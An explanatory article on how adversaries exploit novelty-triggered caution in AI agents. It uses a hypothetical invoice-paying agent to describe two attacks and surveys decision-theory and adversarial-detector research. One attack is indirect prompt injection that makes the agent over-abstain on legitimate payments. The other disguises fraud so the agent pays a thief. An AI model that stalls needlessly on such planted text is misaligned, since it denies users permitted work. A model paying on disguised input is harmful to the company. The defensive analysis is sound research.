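# Manipulating novelty-triggered caution in AI agents

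## How unfamiliar situations make an agent cautious

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files and web pages, sending messages, changing records and spending money. Some developers want their agents to hold back when a situation looks unlike anything in the agent's past experience. An agent with this disposition, called novelty-triggered caution, may refuse the task, ask a person, wait, or fall back on a safe default. Models tend to make more mistakes on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike their training data, so an agent that pauses at such an input gives someone the chance to step in before it makes a mistake.

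An adversary can exploit the same disposition in two ways. One is spurious novelty, which means adding unfamiliar features to a harmless situation to make the agent stop working. The other is routine disguise, which means presenting a dangerous situation as an ordinary one so that it doesn't trigger the agent's caution.

### From observation to action

A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice with a purchase order in the accounting system, and instructs the bank to transfer the money.

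The agent first observes the email, the attached invoice, the supplier's record and the history of payments. The agent, or software around it, then computes a novelty score, which measures how different the situation looks from the agent's past experience. One way is to measure the distance between the new input and stored examples. The system then compares the score with a threshold that the designer chose beforehand. For example, scores might run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.8. The monthly bill from the company's paper supplier scores 0.1, so the agent pays it. An invoice in a language the agent has never processed, for a service nobody at the company has bought before, scores 0.9, so the agent abstains.

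Abstention means withholding an action or an answer, and it covers several different behaviors. The agent can refuse outright, ask the accounts clerk, or leave the invoice in a queue until more information arrives. It can also take a default action that the designer considers safe, such as paying only to a bank account already on file.

In some systems, the score comes from a guardrail, a separate model or filter that checks the agent's inputs or actions. Guardrails can crash or run out of time, so the designer has to choose what happens when a check does not finish. A fail-open system lets the action through, and a fail-closed system blocks it.

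Researchers have built much the same chain around a model's uncertainty about its own output, which is closely related to the novelty score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes how the use of uncertainty scores has changed. Researchers traditionally computed the score after the model had finished, to grade the result. Newer systems use it while the model is still working, to trigger an action. Some measure entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Others have the model answer several times and check whether the answers agree.

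In the simplest of these designs, the agent abstains once the score passes a preset threshold. More elaborate agents try to find the source of the confusion, such as a gap in knowledge or an ambiguous request, or learn to ask the question that would most reduce their uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues note that abstaining is safe but can make the agent less helpful. They also describe threshold methods for deciding when to call a tool as easy to build but brittle.

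Uncertainty and novelty can come apart, so findings about uncertainty do not transfer automatically. The invoice agent may be unsure about a perfectly familiar bill because a smudge hides the total, and it may be wrongly confident about a bill of a kind it has never seen. The nearest match to novelty is epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more data would reduce. (The other part, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the data.)

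Zhang and colleagues observe that uncertainty is largely internal to the model in tasks that consist only of reasoning, but that the environment becomes a dominant source once the model acts in the world. Some frameworks in their survey add the uncertainty an agent inherits from earlier steps to what arises at the current one. With such a score, a confusing attachment at the reading stage could make the invoice agent hesitate at the payment stage, even though the payment itself is ordinary. Outsiders can introduce this kind of uncertainty because they can write to the environment.

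### Risk, ambiguity and irreversible actions

Caution about the unfamiliar has a counterpart in decision theory. Economists call a choice risky when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and ambiguous when they are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the same about yellow, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. Each time, these people choose the bet with known odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

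A designer may want ambiguity aversion in an agent that can take irreversible actions, although some decision theorists consider it a mistake because nobody who maximizes expected utility would choose this way. For example, a company often cannot recall a transfer to a stranger's account, whereas having a clerk phone the supplier first may delay the payment by a day. For a familiar kind of invoice, the agent can estimate the chance of fraud from thousands of past cases. For an unfamiliar kind, any estimate is close to a guess, and an agent that relies on it may pay confidently without evidence. An ambiguity-averse agent leans toward delaying the payment, because it can estimate the consequences of a delay. A standard formal version is the maxmin rule, under which the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result, over all the hypotheses it takes seriously, is best.

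All of this assumes that stopping does little harm and that its effects are well understood. If the invoice is for electricity and the supplier will disconnect the building tomorrow, waiting may do more harm than going ahead.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

A novelty score measures unfamiliarity. Designers use it as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure, but unfamiliarity and danger do not always occur together.

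| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The usual monthly invoice. The agent pays, correctly. | A fraud that looks like routine paperwork. The agent pays the thief. |
| **Unfamiliar** | The first invoice from an honest foreign supplier. The agent stops needlessly. | A crude fraud in a strange format. The agent stops, correctly. |

An agent that stops at the honest foreign supplier's invoice is over-abstaining, because the task is legitimate and safe to complete. Spurious novelty causes the same error with the usual monthly invoice by making it look unfamiliar. Routine disguise makes a fraud that the agent would have stopped look like routine paperwork. Both attacks change the novelty score without changing the real danger.

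Both errors also happen without an adversary. Suppliers redesign their invoices, and a mistyped account number looks like any other. A company that finds one stalled invoice therefore cannot easily tell whether someone stalled it on purpose.

### The adversary and the two attacks

The invoice agent's adversary is an outsider, perhaps a fraudster or someone with a grudge against a supplier. The attacker cannot change the agent's instructions, its model or the company's accounting records, but can add text to material that the agent will later read. Anyone can email the accounts mailbox, and someone who has broken into a supplier's email account can write in the supplier's name, in an existing thread, with a genuine invoice attached. Placing text in a web page, document, tool output or other material the agent will read, rather than addressing the agent directly, is called indirect prompt injection.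 An attacker who can read the supplier's mail also gets some feedback, because a supplier who isn't paid will complain.

Suppose the adversary wants to stop the company from paying the supplier. They fill the footer of the next invoice with garbled legal notices, a few lines of code and a paragraph in a rare script. The novelty score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent sets the invoice aside even though the goods, amount and bank account are all correct. If the agent processes invoices in batches, it may set aside the whole batch.

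To steal money, the adversary needs the opposite effect. On the first of the month, when this supplier always sends its statement, an email arrives with the usual logo, greeting and file name. Only the bank account number is new, and account numbers look arbitrary anyway, so the score stays at 0.15. The agent changes the record and sends the next payment to the thief. Criminals have long used this fraud on human clerks. A careful clerk would catch it by checking the information's provenance, meaning where it came from and who was able to write it, but a novelty score computed from the text alone doesn't measure provenance.

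*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) and *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno et al., 2010) sort attacks on learning systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, partly by the kind of harm they do. An integrity attack gets a harmful input or action accepted, as when spam reaches the inbox, and routine disguise fits this category. Spurious novelty is an availability attack, which stops the system from doing legitimate work. The availability attacks in these papers cause so many errors that a filter becomes useless, but someone attacking an agent may only want to block one payment.

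Barreno and colleagues also classify attacks by how the attacker gains influence. In an exploratory attack, the attacker looks for inputs that the trained system handles badly, without changing the system. In a causative attack, the attacker tampers with the data the system learns from. The invoice attacks above are exploratory. If the agent kept updating its model of normal business from recent mail, the adversary could make the theft causative by sending harmless changes of details every month until the agent treated such changes as familiar.

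### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both ask the models to avoid needless stops as well as reckless actions. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. It says Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm during an agentic task, even if someone asks for them. It also says Claude should not refuse a reasonable request over highly unlikely harms, judge a request harmful from its superficial features, or check in more than a simple agentic task requires. It describes overcaution as a risk just as real as harmfulness. A strange footer on a correct invoice is a superficial feature, so an agent that stops for it has failed by Anthropic's standard too.

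Askell and Carlsmith also discuss whether to govern a model by rules or by judgment. They think clear rules make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly, but that rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated, where judgment can adapt. Anthropic mostly favors judgment, with a few fixed prohibitions. The protection they attribute to rules is mainly against an attacker who wants the model to do harm. A rigid rule for stopping doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the model to stop, because that attacker only has to learn what triggers the rule.

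OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address, and for faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations and to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which requires more careful thought rather than an automatic stop.

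In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, though some changes relate to caution. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk category. It also moved its guidance on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this move but cited an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice.

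The earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has more detail on when to stop. The assistant should lean toward asking for confirmation before potentially costly actions if an instruction seems out of line with what the user wants, if the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where the instructions came from. It should not repeatedly ask for confirmation of trivial actions, since that could train the user to approve everything. These triggers are doubts about instructions rather than novelty itself, though a bizarre invoice could easily raise the same doubts.

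Two worked examples in that edition give different approved responses to suspicious text. In one, a user pastes in an article and asks for an email summarizing it, but a postscript contains instructions to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The approved response is to draft the summary and ask only about the postscript. In the other, a user sends the assistant to a company wiki for new security procedures, where an attacker has inserted an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The approved response is to change nothing until the user confirms. This prevents the harm and is probably right for security settings, but it also lets anyone who can edit the wiki delay a legitimate security update by adding one outlandish line.

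Both companies have a rule against obeying planted text. By default, OpenAI gives web pages, quoted documents and tool outputs no authority to instruct the model, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions in such material as information. The rule helps against planted commands but does less against spurious novelty. If the novelty score is computed over the whole document, a strange footer on the invoice will affect it even if the footer contains no commands and has no authority.

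A user's message sometimes contains unverified text presented as coming from Anthropic or the operator, the business that deploys Claude. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be wary of such text when it would unlock new behavior, but can be less wary when it would make Claude more cautious. For example, Claude can follow a request not to curse because it would honor that request from the user anyway. An attacker might try to exploit this leniency by planting a request for caution in an invoice. Applying the leniency there would be a mistake, because a user is asking for restraint in their own conversation, while the attacker is trying to restrict the company's work.

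## Why one caution rule can be attacked from both sides

Raising the novelty score at which an invoice agent pauses makes it harder for an attacker to stall the agent but easier to get a fraudulent invoice past it, and lowering the score does the opposite. A small statistical model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how steep this trade-off is and how far an attacker has to move the scores before no threshold works.

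### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the scores of safe invoices follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of dangerous invoices follow N(3,1), which has the same standard deviation but a mean of 3. Dangerous invoices therefore tend to look stranger, but the two distributions overlap. The agent pauses when the score is above a threshold t and pays otherwise.

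One invoice in a hundred is dangerous. Pausing on a safe invoice costs the company 10, paying a dangerous one costs 1,000, and correct decisions cost nothing. If Φ(x) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below x, the expected cost per invoice is

0.99 × 10 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.01 × 1,000 × Φ(t − 3).

The first term is the cost of needless pauses and the second is the cost of missed dangers. Raising t shrinks the first and increases the second, so at the best t, a small increase would reduce the first term by as much as it raises the second. That happens when 9.9 times the height of the safe curve at t equals 10 times the height of the dangerous curve. Taking logarithms gives t = 1.5 + (1/3) × ln(9.9/10), or about 1.5. The threshold is almost exactly halfway between the two means because dangerous invoices are about a hundred times rarer than safe ones, but mistakes about them cost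 a hundred times more.

Without an adversary, the detector works well at t = 1.5. The agent pauses on 6.7% of safe invoices and pays 6.7% of dangerous ones, at an expected cost to the company of about 1.3 per invoice. Paying every invoice would cost 10 per invoice, and pausing on every one would cost 9.9.

### Moving the scores

Now suppose an adversary can shift a score by 1 in either direction. A garbled footer adds 1 to the score of a safe invoice, and a copied logo and a well-timed email take 1 off the score of a fraudulent one. Scores then follow N(1,1) for attacked safe invoices and N(2,1) for attacked dangerous ones. With the threshold still at 1.5, both error rates rise to 30.9% and the expected cost rises to about 6.1. The detector now saves the company 3.8 per invoice compared with pausing on everything, down from 8.6.

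The designer can respond by moving the threshold. At t = 2.5, needless pauses under attack fall back to 6.7%, but the agent pays 69.1% of the disguised frauds. At t = 0.5, the two rates swap. Both settings cost about 7.5 per invoice, which is more than leaving the threshold at 1.5. Even for a designer who knows exactly what the adversary is doing, the best threshold is 1.49.

The damage depends on the sum of the two shifts. Moving the threshold can compensate if both groups' scores shift together, but it cannot restore the distance between them. If the adversary could raise safe scores by 2 but not lower dangerous ones, the best threshold would rise to 2.5 and both error rates would again be 30.9%.

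| Sum of the two shifts | Distance left between the means | Both error rates at the best threshold | Expected cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0 | no threshold separates the groups | 9.9 |

When the shifts add up to 3, attacked safe invoices and attacked dangerous invoices have the same distribution of scores. The agent then pauses on the same share of both groups at any threshold, and the company's best option is to have it pause on everything. If the shifts add up to more than 3, the attacked dangerous invoices look more ordinary than the attacked safe ones.

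Higher stakes make the agent easier to stall. If a missed danger costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the best threshold when there is no adversary drops to about 0.73. The agent then pays only 1.2% of dangerous invoices but pauses on 23% of safe ones, and an adversary who adds 1 to a safe invoice's score stops it 61% of the time. Setting a low threshold for large transfers is therefore sensible, but it also makes them the easiest transfers to block.

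This crude model assumes that scores are normally distributed, but real scores may not be. The collapse at the bottom of the table doesn't depend on that assumption, because any rule that uses only the score treats safe and dangerous cases alike whenever an adversary can give them the same distribution of scores. The model also includes only one signal. A second signal that the adversary can't influence, such as a phone call to the supplier, could still separate safe cases from dangerous ones.

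The assumption that the adversary attacks every invoice matters more. A thief has reason to disguise every fraud, but a saboteur may care about only one supplier, so the average costs in the table overstate the harm from sabotage. The error rates still apply to the invoice under attack, whose chance of stalling rises from 6.7% to 30.9% even if the company's overall average hardly changes. The model also understates the defender's risk in one respect, because adversaries can try again. If a thief sends three disguised invoices and their scores vary independently, the chance that the agent pays at least one is about two in three.

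### Guarding against the worst case

A bare threshold doesn't specify what might be wrong with a strange invoice. An ambiguity-averse agent improves on this by considering explicit hypotheses, but it is open to the same two attacks, and in its strictest form it is easier to manipulate than the threshold.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about an invoice, one normal and one strange. Paying gains the company 10 if the normal hypothesis is true and loses it 100 if the strange one is. Pausing is worth 0 either way. If the agent gives the strange hypothesis probability p, the expected value of paying is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore pays as long as p is below 1/11, about 9.1%.

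An agent that follows the maxmin rule compares worst cases. Once it includes the strange hypothesis in the set it takes seriously, the worst result of paying is −100 and the worst result of pausing is 0, so it pauses. The calculation doesn't use the probability p, so a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance of being true stops the agent as surely as one with a one-in-two chance.

This makes spurious novelty easy for a saboteur to exploit, because the planted text only has to make the agent consider fraud, even as an unlikely explanation. Suppose the designer uses a novelty score to decide when the agent should consider strange explanations at all. A small increase that pushes the score over the threshold can then take the agent from ignoring a hypothesis to letting that hypothesis determine its decision.

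Milder versions of the rule give the agent a range of probabilities instead of a bare list. If the agent thinks the chance of the strange hypothesis is 0–2%, it calculates with 2% and pays. If confusing text widens the range to 0–10%, the agent pauses because 10% is above 1/11 (about 9%), even if its best single guess is still 1%.

The reverse attack removes a hypothesis. If the usual logo, a known sender and an existing email thread persuade the agent to consider only the normal hypothesis, the worst result of paying becomes +10, so the agent pays. An expected-value agent that kept a 1% suspicion would also pay if the possible loss were 100, but it would pause if the loss were 100,000, because an expected loss of 1,000 far outweighs a gain of 10. The maxmin agent would pay in both cases because it ignores any loss under the discarded hypothesis.

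Worst-case reasoning is defensible when somebody hostile chooses the odds. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, treat Ellsberg's urn as a game in which one player picks a bet and another decides how many balls of each color go in. The first player's best choice depends on the second player's aims, which can range from direct opposition to full cooperation. A fraudster gains roughly what the company loses, so an agent facing one does well to expect the worst. But if expecting the worst makes the agent pause, it helps a saboteur who gains from the delay. The agent usually doesn't know which of the two it is facing, or whether it is facing anyone.

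### Opponents who create ambiguity on purpose

Since about 2011, economists have studied what a person can gain by deliberately creating ambiguity for someone who dislikes it. They study sales, negotiations and advice rather than AI agents, and the trigger in their models is ambiguity rather than novelty. The models are relevant here because their results are proofs about an opponent who knows and exploits the other side's attitude to uncertainty.

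Riedel and Sass, in *The strategic use of ambiguity*, let players in a game base their moves on an Ellsberg urn as well as on precise random devices such as coins. The classical Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, remain, and new equilibria with different outcomes can appear. Sass (2013) adds in her dissertation, *Ellsberg games and the strategic use of ambiguity*, that a player in a two-player game can become immune to the opponent's ambiguity by playing the strategy with the best guaranteed result, provided the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomize over all their options. This does little to help the invoice agent, because its best guaranteed result comes from pausing, which is what the saboteur wanted.

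*The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) shows that a seller, too, can earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer by committing to rules of sale and then hiding some of them. An earlier version (Di Tillio and colleagues, 2012) found that the seller's share grows with the number of possible buyer types. When the buyer's type can lie anywhere on a continuous interval, the best ambiguous rules leave the buyer with no surplus.

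*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) describes the method that transfers most directly to an agent reading its mail. In its example, two people each choose whether to lie about their private information. Telling the truth gives a payoff of 2 if the other person is the favorable type and 1 if not, while lying gives 3 or 0. Each person thinks the favorable type has probability 2/3, so lying is worth 2 on average and honesty about 1.67. Before they report, a mediator sends each of them a message under one of two codes, without revealing which. Under one code, the message means that the other person is certainly the favorable type, and under the other, that they certainly are not. Someone who updates on each code separately now thinks the probability could be 0 or 1. If they judge each option by its worst case, they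 tell the truth, because honesty gives at least 1 and lying could give 0. The message reversed their choice without giving them usable information. The designer in this example wanted honesty, but the same method could serve a harmful aim.

### How meaningless messages can stop every payment

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) applies the idea to a sender who wants a receiver to take a particular action. The sender is a drug company, and the receiver is a physician choosing between the company's brand-name drug and a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, but the generic may not. The physician prefers the generic unless the probability that it is ineffective exceeds p*, the price difference divided by the treatment value lost if the generic fails.

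If the price difference is 10 and the lost treatment value is 110, then p* is 1/11, and the physician's problem has the same numbers as the invoice agent's. Prescribing the generic corresponds to paying the invoice, and prescribing the brand-name drug corresponds to pausing. The company that wants physicians to stop prescribing the generic corresponds to a saboteur who wants the agent to stop.

Suppose 1% of invoices are dangerous and the saboteur controls a screening service that marks each invoice before the agent sees it. The agent knows how the service works. This assumption is standard in what economists call persuasion games, where the sender commits to a rule for sending messages and the receiver knows the rule.

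Suppose first that an expected-value agent handles 1,000 invoices, 10 of them dangerous. The saboteur does best by flagging all 10 dangerous invoices and 100 safe ones. The probability that a flagged invoice is dangerous is then 10/110, or 1/11. At that probability the agent is indifferent between pausing and paying, and because the model's tie-breaking rule favors the saboteur, it pauses on all 110. If the saboteur flagged any more safe invoices, the probability would fall below 1/11 and the agent would ignore the flags. The saboteur can therefore stop at most 11% of payments. In general, the maximum share is the prior probability of danger divided by p*.

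The saboteur uses ambiguous marks against a maxmin agent. The service stamps every invoice A or B. In one codebook, A means dangerous and B means safe, and the other codebook reverses the meanings. A draw from an urn of unknown composition decides which codebook applies, and nobody learns the result. When the agent sees an A, it updates separately under each codebook, so the invoice is certainly dangerous under one and certainly safe under the other. The worst result of paying is −100, so the agent pauses. It pauses after a B for the same reason. The stamps give the agent no usable information, yet the saboteur now stops all the payments instead of 11% of them.

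Statisticians call this widening of beliefs dilation. Beauchêne and colleagues illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. The observer doesn't know how the tosses are related, and the second "toss" might just consist of turning the coin over. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 1/2. Whichever way the first lands, the observer then knows only that the chance is somewhere from 0 to 1, so an observation that should have been harmless has made their estimate less precise.

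The result extends to any finite number of states and actions. If the action the sender always wants is also the receiver's safest (the one with the best worst case), the sender can get a maxmin receiver to take it every time. Designers of cautious agents make pausing the safest action, so the condition will often hold for a saboteur who wants the agent to pause.

A maxmin agent pays only if the probability of danger is at most 1/11 under every codebook it considers. Adding a codebook can only make that condition harder to meet, so in this model manufactured ambiguity can stop payments but not cause them. A thief who wants the agent to pay has to get it to consider fewer codebooks.

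Physicians who understood the drug company's scheme could refuse to listen and would be better off, but an agent whose job is to read the accounts mailbox can't refuse. Even when the receiver can refuse, that doesn't always solve the problem. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that if the receiver would benefit from the best unambiguous messages, the sender can mix in enough of them to keep the receiver willing to listen and still gain from the ambiguous ones.

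### Agents that keep to a plan

Before any stamp arrives, the agent in the stamp example could compare whole plans. Paying every invoice regardless of the stamp is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9 per invoice, under both codebooks. Pausing on every invoice is worth 0. Paying only on A is worth 9.9 under one codebook and −1 under the other. Under the maxmin rule, the agent should therefore ignore the stamps. Yet once a stamp arrives, the same rule leads it to pause. Decision theorists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency, and Bose and Renou acknowledge that their construction exploits it.

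The attack fails against an agent that sticks to its original plan. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves that when sender and receiver both follow the maxmin rule and the receiver is dynamically consistent, ambiguous messages gain the sender nothing over ordinary ones. The proof uses the minimax theorem to show that the receiver's best plan against the whole set of codebooks is also a best response to some single codebook in the set, or to a mixture of them. The sender could have used that codebook or mixture openly and done at least as well. In Cheng's example, a politician wants a voter to choose the status quo. The politician succeeds three quarters of the time with ordinary messages and every time with ambiguous ones, but the ambiguous ones work this well only if the voter abandons the earlier plan. For the invoice agent, consistency lowers the most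 the saboteur can achieve from 100% back to 11%.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to milder degrees of ambiguity aversion. The sender still never gains from ambiguity if a consistent receiver has only two actions, such as paying and pausing, but sometimes can if the receiver has three or more, as an agent that can pay, ask or refuse does.

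In their example, a banking regulator designs stress tests to steer an investor among three investments, one of them socially harmful. The best ordinary test is worth 1.25 to the regulator, while an ambiguous procedure that might use either a fully informative test or an uninformative one is worth 1.28. An ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the possibility of the uninformative test, and so follows recommendations that would otherwise lead to the harmful investment. The investor also does slightly better than under the ordinary test. Ambiguity may therefore steer a consistent receiver with three options, but in general a consistent receiver never ends up worse off than with no communication, whereas an inconsistent one can.

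These theorems assume that the receiver knows every message that might arrive, and what it could mean, before settling on a plan, which limits how far they apply to a real agent. An agent facing truly unfamiliar input has no such list, because nobody planned for that input. A general instruction to ignore marks of unknown meaning would make the agent ignore the stamps, but also some real warnings.

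The models also assume that the sender doesn't know how the ambiguity will resolve, which is why they use an urn or an independent third party. But a saboteur who pastes garbled text onto a genuine invoice knows that the invoice is genuine. Cheng and colleagues show that if the sender has such knowledge and the receiver is aware of it, the benefit of ambiguity disappears in their model, because the receiver takes into account what the sender's choice reveals. This protects an agent only if it suspects a sender with a motive, which it won't do if it treats a strange footer as a fact about the world rather than something a person chose to write.

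### Planted evidence and expected-value agents

A defender of ambiguity aversion can fairly reply that expected-value agents can be manipulated too. At a prior of 1%, the odds of danger are 1 to 99, and the agent pauses once they pass 1 to 10, so it will pause on evidence more than 9.9 times as common among dangerous invoices as among safe ones. If the agent believes that garbled footers are 20 times as common on fraudulent invoices, one footer raises its estimate from 1% to about 17%, and it pauses. A saboteur who puts such a footer on every invoice can stop every payment, just as the ambiguous stamps did.

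The thief can exploit the same rule by making an invoice look familiar. Suppose the agent initially estimates a 20% chance that an invoice from an unknown supplier is fraudulent, which is well above the 1/11 threshold. If the thief adds familiar cues that the agent believes are more than 2.5 times as common on honest invoices as on fraudulent ones, the estimate falls below 1/11 and the agent pays.

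The 11% ceiling does not protect the agent in these cases because it applies only to an agent that knows how the messages are produced. An agent that learned its statistics from ordinary mail, before anyone had a reason to plant footers, is wrong about what a footer now means. Choosing expected value over maxmin does not correct that error.

Still, only strong enough evidence changes the expected-value agent's decision. If it considers the two codebooks equally likely, the stamps A and B have no effect on it. After an A, it still puts the probability of danger at 1%, and it pays. A weak cue shifts its estimate only a little, but may be enough to make a strict maxmin agent admit or remove a hypothesis.

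The two agents also respond differently to experience. Suppose the company finds that the garbled footer now appears on all of its fraudulent invoices and half of its safe ones. Because the footer is only twice as common among frauds, it raises an expected-value agent's estimate of fraud from 1% to about 2%, too little to stop a payment. A strict maxmin agent still refuses to pay, because the strange hypothesis remains possible and the agent's rule ignores how probable it is. To resume payments, the agent needs another rule that drops hypotheses once they become too improbable, and a thief can then exploit that rule by supplying the familiar details that satisfy it.

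## Attacks on the detectors that measure novelty

The threshold model in the previous section assumed that an adversary could shift a novelty score by one standard deviation. Attacks on real detectors often shift scores so far that unfamiliar inputs are rated more familiar than familiar ones. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, where the detectors measure novelty itself. There is less evidence on language models, and it mostly concerns uncertainty.

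### How detectors compute a novelty score

Many detectors take their score from a model that already does another job. Suppose a classifier sorts scanned mail into invoices, statements and reminders. For each scan it produces three numbers called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. Another is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3, or about 1.10, when the three classes share it equally. Both scores work only if the classifier's probabilities are more evenly spread when an input is unlike its training data.

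For an ordinary invoice, the logits might be 4, 1 and 0. The highest probability is then 0.94, so the first score is 0.06, and the entropy is 0.27. For a kind of document that was not in the classifier's training data, the logits might be 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The highest probability then falls to 0.41, so the first score rises to 0.59, and the entropy rises to 1.08.

Other detectors look inside the network, at the list of numbers h(x) that a hidden layer computes for input x. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

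D(x) = min over classes c of [h(x) − μ_c]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [h(x) − μ_c]

Here μ_c is the average of h over the training examples of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class. A deviation counts more in directions where the training data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, moving one unit along the first adds 1 to D, while moving one unit along the second adds 100.

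A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, so a detector can score a text by its average surprise:

S = −(1/n) Σ ln P(token t | earlier tokens)

When only a model's answers are available, the detector can ask the same question K times and measure how much the answers disagree. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the share of the K answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are "pay", confidence is 0.7 and a disagreement score would be 0.3.

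### How small changes move the score

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a logit is a weighted sum of them with weights of typical size 0.016. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise some and lower others so that every change moves the logit in the same direction. The logit then moves by about 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.016, or 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. This is why an alteration that a person can hardly see may have a large effect on the score, while ordinary camera noise does not.

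In the mail example, moving each logit by 1.5 in the useful direction is enough to make the two documents trade places:

| Document | Logits | Highest probability | 1 − highest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Familiar, altered | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| Unfamiliar, altered | 2.5, −0.7, −1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

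Real networks are not simple weighted sums, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the best direction after each one. This method, called projected gradient descent, normally requires access to the model's parameters.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) formally defines the two directions of attack. The detector treats an input x as novel when its novelty score g(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and the attacker can change the input by at most ε. In spurious novelty, the attacker starts with a familiar input and looks for a change δ within that limit such that g(x + δ) > τ. In routine disguise, the attacker starts with an unfamiliar input and looks for a δ such that g(x + δ) ≤ τ. Researchers also test detectors against both attacks at once, which is strictly harder for the detector, as the threshold model would predict.

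### From the first attacks to HALO

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested routine disguise against ODIN, then one of the best detectors. ODIN softens the classifier's softmax probabilities and slightly adjusts each image before scoring it. Its classifier was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. ODIN detected more than 78% of unaltered unfamiliar images. It missed 97.4% of ImageNet pictures when attackers changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 68.8% when the limit was 8. A detector whose classifier had been trained to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images did better, missing 47.5% at the larger limit.

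Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial content-moderation service whose parameters they could not see. They estimated how to alter each image by sending the service queries, about 3,000 per image on average. Clarifai then put all 30 of their harmless images, which included handwritten digits and pure noise, in categories such as "explicit" or "drugs". The service was checking for forbidden content rather than novelty, but the attack would have caused the same kind of stoppage, with human moderators reviewing safe pictures.

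Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested attacks that made familiar images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar images look familiar. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. On CIFAR-10, the best existing detector accepted 4.2% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 99.0% when both sets of images were attacked, although no pixel changed by more than 1/255. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in feature space, was also vulnerable, and its share rose from 31.0% to 89.8%.

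Their remedy, ALOE, trains the classifier on altered familiar images and altered outliers. On CIFAR-10, combining ALOE with ODIN reduced the share of altered outliers accepted as familiar to 41.6%. ALOE alone reduced it to 0.7% on a set of traffic signs, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even the combination accepted 88.5%. Robustness evidently depends heavily on how distinct the familiar inputs are.

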